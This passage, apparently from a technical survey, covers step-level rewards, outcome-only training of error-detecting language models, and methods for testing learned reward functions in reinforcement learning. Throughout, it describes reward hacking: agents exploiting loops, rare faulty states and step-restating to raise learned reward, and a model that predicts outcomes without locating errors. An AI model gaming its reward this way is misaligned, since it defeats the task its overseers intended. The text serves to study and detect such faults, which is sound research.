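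These *Monte Carlo* labels are state values: they estimate how likely the model is to succeed from a given point. Using them as rewards can cause the same problem as with the agent that stands on the stairs. Suppose the success rate is 40% before the first step and 50%, 80% and 100% after the three steps of a solution. Rewarding each step with the success rate after it gives a total of 2.3. Restating the second step would leave the success rate at 80% but raise the total to 3.1. If the reward for each step is instead the change in the success rate, the total is 0.6 with or without the restated step.

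The change in success rate is the step's advantage under the model that writes the continuations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is optimal, but that rewarding steps with expected returns can lead to a suboptimal policy.

They also ask whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder. Like Efroni and colleagues, they fit step rewards to the known total for each run. For $n$ runs of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated return of any new policy is at most about

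$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $C$ measures coverage. For each step in each state, we divide how often the new policy takes it by how often it appears in the data. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a run consists of ten choices between two options, the state records only the number of choices made so far, and the data contains random choices. $C$ is then at most 2, although any particular run appears only once in 1,024. Outcomes need more data than step labels by a factor that grows only polynomially with the length of the run. A version of the result covers comparisons of whole runs.

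The guarantee can be weak for language models. A language model's state is normally the whole text so far, so reaching a particular state at the last step means having written one particular answer. The ratio for that step is then the same as for the whole answer, and $C$ can be enormous unless different texts count as the same state.

### Finding the wrong step from outcomes alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to find errors in solutions without giving them any step labels. Their method, TIPS, has a model write out its reasoning about a solution, label each step and predict whether the final answer is correct. The model gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels aren't rewarded directly, but checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome. For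 example, one model noticed that a solution had treated 0 raised to a huge power as if it were a number raised to the power of 0.

They tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. The table compares ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The F1 score is high only if a model does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

| Training method | Labels used | F1 score |
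|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8 |
| SCAN | Monte Carlo step labels | 61.7 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |

With a version of the model designed for longer reasoning, TIPS raised the score from 60.3 to 85.2. An older model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, but it differs in too many other ways for a fair comparison of human labels with outcomes.

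Much of the improvement comes from written reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' tests, TIPS raised the model's F1 score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning first. The method can also fail. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its improved ability to predict outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the errors in them.

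Better error detection also improved the choice of answers surprisingly little. The reasoning model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and its picks were correct 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% after. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have reached 78.1%. These figures understate how useful process labels are for finding out what to fix, but they show that a method can get much better at judging steps while barely improving at ranking whole solutions.

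### Agents that use tools

A language model that works as an agent may search the web, run programs and edit files for hours. People can't compare such runs in a few seconds, and often a program checks the result instead, for example by inspecting a database after the last step. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a score for the final result can rank a successful run above a failed one, but can't distinguish useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones. It proposes tool calls as the natural boundaries for assigning credit, because each one changes the information available to the agent.

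*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also divides runs into segments and calculates a separate advantage for each. A bad tool call can then count against the agent even if the run succeeds. However, the paper cites an earlier experiment, ToRL, where penalties for code that failed to execute made agents worse. An agent may need to run faulty code to find the fault, so a penalty for every failed attempt can discourage it from trying. The paper also reviews work in which agents learned to search in several steps from a reward for the outcome alone.

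*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports that spreading credit evenly over a run works better than trying to credit only the steps that made progress. Suppose an agent reads an airline's cancellation rules and then books a ticket. Only the booking changes the database, so a program that gives credit just for changes it can detect gives the agent none for reading the rules. Spreading credit evenly rewards the reading too, but it also rewards any useless steps in the same run. The paper's measure of how much such a program can observe can't exceed the share of steps that change something, and it reached only about 0.4 on the best of the common benchmarks examined.

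These findings are compatible if targeted credit requires something that can judge the steps a checker misses. *Coverage, Not Targeting* limits its argument to cases without such a judge or known correct labels. But a reliable judge is hard to train for this work. On AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in an agent's run, TIPS raised the three tested models' average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to between 45% and 49%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent often fails because of something it didn't do, such as gathering enough evidence, so there may be no single wrong step to find.

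### When a program can check the result

When a program can check the result, training no longer depends on people comparing answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists mathematics, coding, games and simulations as common examples. The program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests, millions of times and at little cost. The reward still comes only at the end. Rewards for individual steps give more guidance, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if they are badly designed.

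A maths solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and a program can pass its tests while being impossible to maintain. Step labels or human judgements remain useful when those faults matter.

Most requests to a chatbot have no result to check. Whether an explanation is useful, or an answer follows the spirit of an instruction, depends on context, so Hu and colleagues use reward models trained on preferences. Step labels don't solve this problem. Yin and colleagues note that there is often no clear standard for judging a single stretch of a summary or conversation, while people can compare complete texts more easily. A sentence that looks unnecessary may be needed to understand the next paragraph, so a labeller has to read the whole answer before judging it.

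## Checking a learned reward against whole trajectories

A learned reward can predict comparisons of short segments well and still rank whole trajectories wrongly. Researchers can look for such faults with a series of tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. They can check the reward on new segment comparisons, then check it on comparisons of whole trajectories, then compare it with the true reward if the task has one, and finally train a new agent on it.

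### Predicting held-out comparisons

The simplest test is to set some comparisons aside, fit the reward to the rest, and count how often the labeller chose the segment with the higher learned total in the comparisons set aside. Those comparisons must not influence the fit. The validation set that Christiano and colleagues used doesn't qualify, because they adjusted the weight penalty according to its loss. Setting aside whole runs is also safer, because segments from the same run can overlap or look almost the same.

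The test pairs should be a random sample. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that pairs chosen because the reward model was uncertain about them contained more ties than random pairs. Accuracy on such pairs would understate how well the reward predicts preferences between ordinary pairs.

Agreement between labellers indicates what accuracy to expect from a learned reward. Suppose two labellers agree on 80% of pairs. If every pair is equally difficult, each labeller gives the more popular answer 89% of the time, so no reward can predict more than 89% of answers. If labellers instead all agree on 60% of pairs and guess on the rest, the limit is 80%. A learned reward with an accuracy of 79% is therefore close to the limit, while one with 65% is missing something that labellers agree about. A score well above 89% would suggest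 that test answers had leaked into the training data.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the sizes of the rewards are right. In the three-state example, a fit that gives c a reward of 1.5 instead of 2 still picks the better segment in every pair of two-step segments where one is better, but it ranks some ten-step trajectories wrongly. The cross-entropy loss can reveal this error, because the learned reward predicts that 82% of labellers prefer (a,c) to (a,a), when the true figure is 88%.

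### A disaster in one segment out of 200

Suppose a kitchen robot spills boiling water on someone in one segment out of 200. About 1% of random pairs contain such a segment. A reward that doesn't penalize spills would still rank perhaps half of these pairs correctly because of other differences between the segments, so its accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. With 200 test pairs and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points, which would hide the drop. There is also a 13% chance that the test contains no spill.

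If an episode has 200 segments and spills happen independently, the share of episodes with at least one spill is

$$1 - \Big(\frac{199}{200}\Big)^{200} \approx 63\%$$

Fewer episodes contain a disaster if the bad segments come in clusters. For example, if each disaster lasted ten segments, the same rate of 1 bad segment in 200 would affect only about 10% of episodes.

These figures describe behaviour in the test data, but training can change how the agent behaves. If carrying the pot over people's heads saves time, an agent trained on the faulty reward may do it in every episode. A low average error on the collected segments doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training may steer the agent toward the rare cases in which the reward is wrong.

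Researchers can stage disasters in a simulator, add them to the test and report the accuracy on those pairs separately. But comparisons of short segments mostly show that a disaster is bad, and show little about how bad it is. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for an ordinary segment and −2 for a segment with a spill. It correctly predicts that nearly everyone prefers the ordinary segment. Over 200 segments, however, an episode with one spill totals 197, while a slightly slower episode with no spill, at 0.98 per segment, totals 196. An agent trained on this reward would accept the spill to save a little time.

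### Comparing whole episodes

To find errors like this, people have to compare whole episodes, or at least much longer segments, that were not used to fit the reward. Researchers can then count how often people choose the episode with the higher total learned reward. The test should include pairs of episodes that are close in quality and pairs that differ in length, since almost any learned reward will rank a success above an immediate crash.

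Whole trajectories take longer to label than short clips. In Christiano's robot tasks, a 1,000-step episode lasts 25 to 100 seconds, so 100 pairs contain 1.4 to 5.6 hours of video. Contractors needed about an hour or less for 700 comparisons of short clips. One hundred pairs give a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem.

If the learned reward and the labellers disagree mainly about episodes of different lengths, the undetermined constant may be wrong. Researchers can check whether subtracting the same number $c$ from every step would correct the ranking. Suppose people prefer a 60-step episode with a learned total of 30 to a 100-step episode with a total of 45. To match their choice, we need

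$$30 - 60c > 45 - 100c$$

so $c$ must be above 0.375. Suppose they also prefer an 80-step episode with a total of 41 to a 50-step episode with a total of 20. This requires $c$ to be below 0.7, so subtracting 0.5 would fix the first pair without spoiling the second. If many pairs give contradictory limits, something else is wrong. Researchers who correct the constant this way need new episodes to test the result.

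Missing history can cause disagreements even when episodes have the same length. To test for this, researchers can show one group of labellers only a pair of clips, and show another group the same pair along with the earlier part of each run. If the groups often answer differently, the reward probably needs information about the past.

Third, the learned reward may include expected future success, in which case it will be too high for episodes where the agent repeatedly approaches the goal without reaching it. Researchers can show labellers how the original clips continued and ask them to compare the clips again. If many labellers change their minds, their first answers probably included a prediction of how the clips would continue. If they don't, fitting the reward model may have spread credit to the steps before a success.

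Judgements of whole episodes can also be wrong, because labellers may forget events or give too much weight to the ending. Researchers can show labellers a timeline of important events, or ask some of them to compare the same episodes again.

Even if the learned reward ranks every episode correctly, it may divide the credit between steps wrongly. In a related test on policies, Taranovic and colleagues ranked the actions in each segment by how likely the expert policy was to take them, and again by how likely their trained policy was. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.22 for policies trained with whole-segment weights and 0.05 for those trained with single-step weights. A policy can work fairly well even if its ranking differs from the expert's. In the lever-pulling task, the whole-segment policy succeeded more than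 half the time despite a correlation of −0.26.

### Measuring the distance from a known reward

On benchmark tasks with a known reward, researchers can calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the learned and true returns of many episodes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, convert it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the returns are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

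This distance can be misleading when episodes start in different states. On the nine-square floor, one robot takes a shortest route from A1 and another wastes two moves first, so their true returns are 7 and 5. Two robots that do the same from B2 get 9 and 7. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus potential shaping based on state value, the four learned returns are 0, −2, 0 and −2. The correlation between true and learned returns is then only 0.71 and the distance is 0.38, even though both rewards have the same optimal policies.

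Gleave and colleagues therefore propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes potential shaping before it calculates the correlation. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. The second term then contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the third $+\Phi(s)$, which cancel this addition. The terms containing the average potential also cancel, so the shaped and unshaped rewards give the same result.

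EPIC then computes the distance from the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance ignores differences in scale, constant shifts and potential shaping. Ignoring a constant shift is safe in the endless, discounted tasks that EPIC assumes. If a task can end early, researchers also need to include steps in the end state, with a reward of 0, or the test can miss a harmful constant shift.

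Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze where the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They calculated each reward's distance from the true one using steps from random behaviour, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. Returns closer to 0 are better.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixed steps | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
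|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to numerical rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

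For the learned rewards, a small distance was associated with good performance, even after the wall moved. A program that knew the true reward generated all the training data, so the good result for comparisons doesn't show how well human answers would work.

The researchers designed the last reward to go undetected by the test. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert runs rarely or never reach that spot, so the distance measured on them is tiny, but a new agent trained on this reward performs very badly. The mixture covers enough of the maze to reveal the fault. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box can only detect problems on the steps it includes.

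Their guarantee has the same limitation. If the learned reward has an EPIC distance of $D$ from the true reward $R$, the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

in true return. $K$ is large if the best policy for either reward often takes steps that are rare in the test. Even with $K = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of size 1, a distance of 0.069 allows a loss of up to 110, when the largest possible loss is 200. With $K = 2$, the limit is above 200 and guarantees nothing.

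*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is "sound". With a sound measure, a small distance would guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns the agent could get. For example, suppose two reward functions both give 10 or −10 at each step, depending on a coin toss the agent can't influence. One also gives 0.1 for moving left and −0.1 for moving right, and the other does the reverse. The coin toss dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.01, even though the two functions have opposite optimal policies.

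EPIC combines states at random, so some of the resulting steps could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

While the two demonstration-based rewards were being learned in Gleave's maze, the agents training on them reached returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained on the finished rewards got about −27 and −31. An agent's success during reward learning therefore doesn't show that the reward can train a new agent.

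In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested rewards learned from comparisons by freezing each reward, training new agents on it from scratch and measuring their true returns. On the Half-Cheetah robot, they varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse.

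McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better agents produced too few clips of bad and middling behaviour. A new agent begins by moving at random, so it needs a reward that can guide it from poor to good movement. A reward fitted mostly to clips of good running may not do this. They didn't find a significant effect of longer training in a simpler environment with few states.

That environment had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and the reward network sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. When the researchers used a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging shrank the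 mistaken rewards.

Researchers should train several new agents from different random starting points. If a faulty reward misled 40% of new agents, a test with one agent would miss the fault 60% of the time, and a test with five would miss it 8% of the time.

It also helps to calculate the original agent's return under the frozen reward. If a new agent behaves worse than the original but has a higher learned return, the learned reward gives a higher return to the worse behaviour. If the new agent behaves worse and its learned return is also lower, training may have failed to find good behaviour that would earn a high learned return. Without a true reward, people can judge which agent behaves better by comparing their runs.

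The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied this test to reward functions corrected with feedback. New agents performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance declined when the agents trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps. This may avoid the decline, but it doesn't remove the fault in the reward, so a test should also continue beyond that number.

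McKinney and colleagues accept that a failed test may not matter to someone who only needs the original agent to work well enough in its original environment. That person can keep the agent and discard the reward. The test matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger learning algorithm or a different agent.

### Looking for loops

A new agent may also discover a loop that earns reward without making progress. Researchers can search its runs for states that it visits twice, at times $i$ and $j$, and add up the learned reward in between:

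$$\sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

If the learned reward between two visits to the same position adds up to a positive total, a person should watch that part of the run. A walking robot needs to repeat its steps, but a delivery robot that keeps circling its destination is exploiting the reward. If a robot never returns to exactly the same position, a reviewer can search for nearly identical positions instead.

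An agent may earn more by repeating a loop than by finishing its task if the episode is long enough. Suppose the learned reward is 50 for finishing and 0.4 per step for looping. In a 100-step episode, looping earns 40, so the agent finishes the task. In a 200-step episode, looping earns 80, and the agent may never finish. Researchers should therefore also train agents with longer time limits than those used during reward learning.

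A search of recorded runs can't find loops that no agent has tried. In small environments, a program can check every possible loop. In larger ones, researchers can train some agents with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, then remove the bonus and see which behaviour the agents settle on.

### What simulated labellers hide

Researchers often test their methods with programs that compare segments by their true reward. This is fast and lets them measure the agent's true return, but it removes many of the problems that real labellers might cause.

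B-Pref makes these tests more realistic with six kinds of simulated labeller. One always prefers the segment with the higher true total. The others each make one change:

- adding logistic noise
- reversing 10% of answers
- declining to compare two segments with low rewards
- calling similar totals equal
- giving more weight to later steps

The last labeller multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each step further from the end. In a 50-step segment, the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last step.

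Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a version of Christiano's method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often performed poorly when the answers were noisy or 10% of them were reversed. That 10% is twice the error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed for pairs with an obvious answer.

All six labellers calculate their answers from the true rewards inside the segment. None considers what happens before or after the segment, or judges decisions by regret. Their disagreements never come from having different goals. A method can therefore do well with all six and still fail with people whose answers don't fit the assumed preference model.

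B-Pref's tasks give reward at nearly every step, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes. Lee and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones during runs by the trained agent and found they matched reasonably well. But those runs can't reveal false rewards in places the agent doesn't visit.

Simulated labellers can still help compare methods. Taranovic and colleagues used both simulated and human labels for two robot-arm tasks, with 50 comparisons per policy. Success rates under the two kinds of label aren't directly comparable, because even imitation, which ignores the labels, changed from 69% to 45% on button pressing and from 48% to 74% on door opening. The table therefore shows how far two methods' success rates were above or below imitation's, in percentage points.

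| Method and task | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS, button | +13 | +12 |
| PAWS, door | +17 | +12 |
| Contrastive preference learning, button | +1 | +3 |
| Contrastive preference learning, door | −12 | −18 |

In both tasks, the simulated labels correctly predicted which method would do better. This is weak evidence that they would do so elsewhere, because there were only two tasks and ten human labellers.

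Researchers could make simulated tests harder by including labellers who judge by regret or bootstrapped return, have false expectations, or disagree about the goal. These tests would show which kinds of judgement make a method fail, but researchers would still have to test people to find out how common those judgements are.
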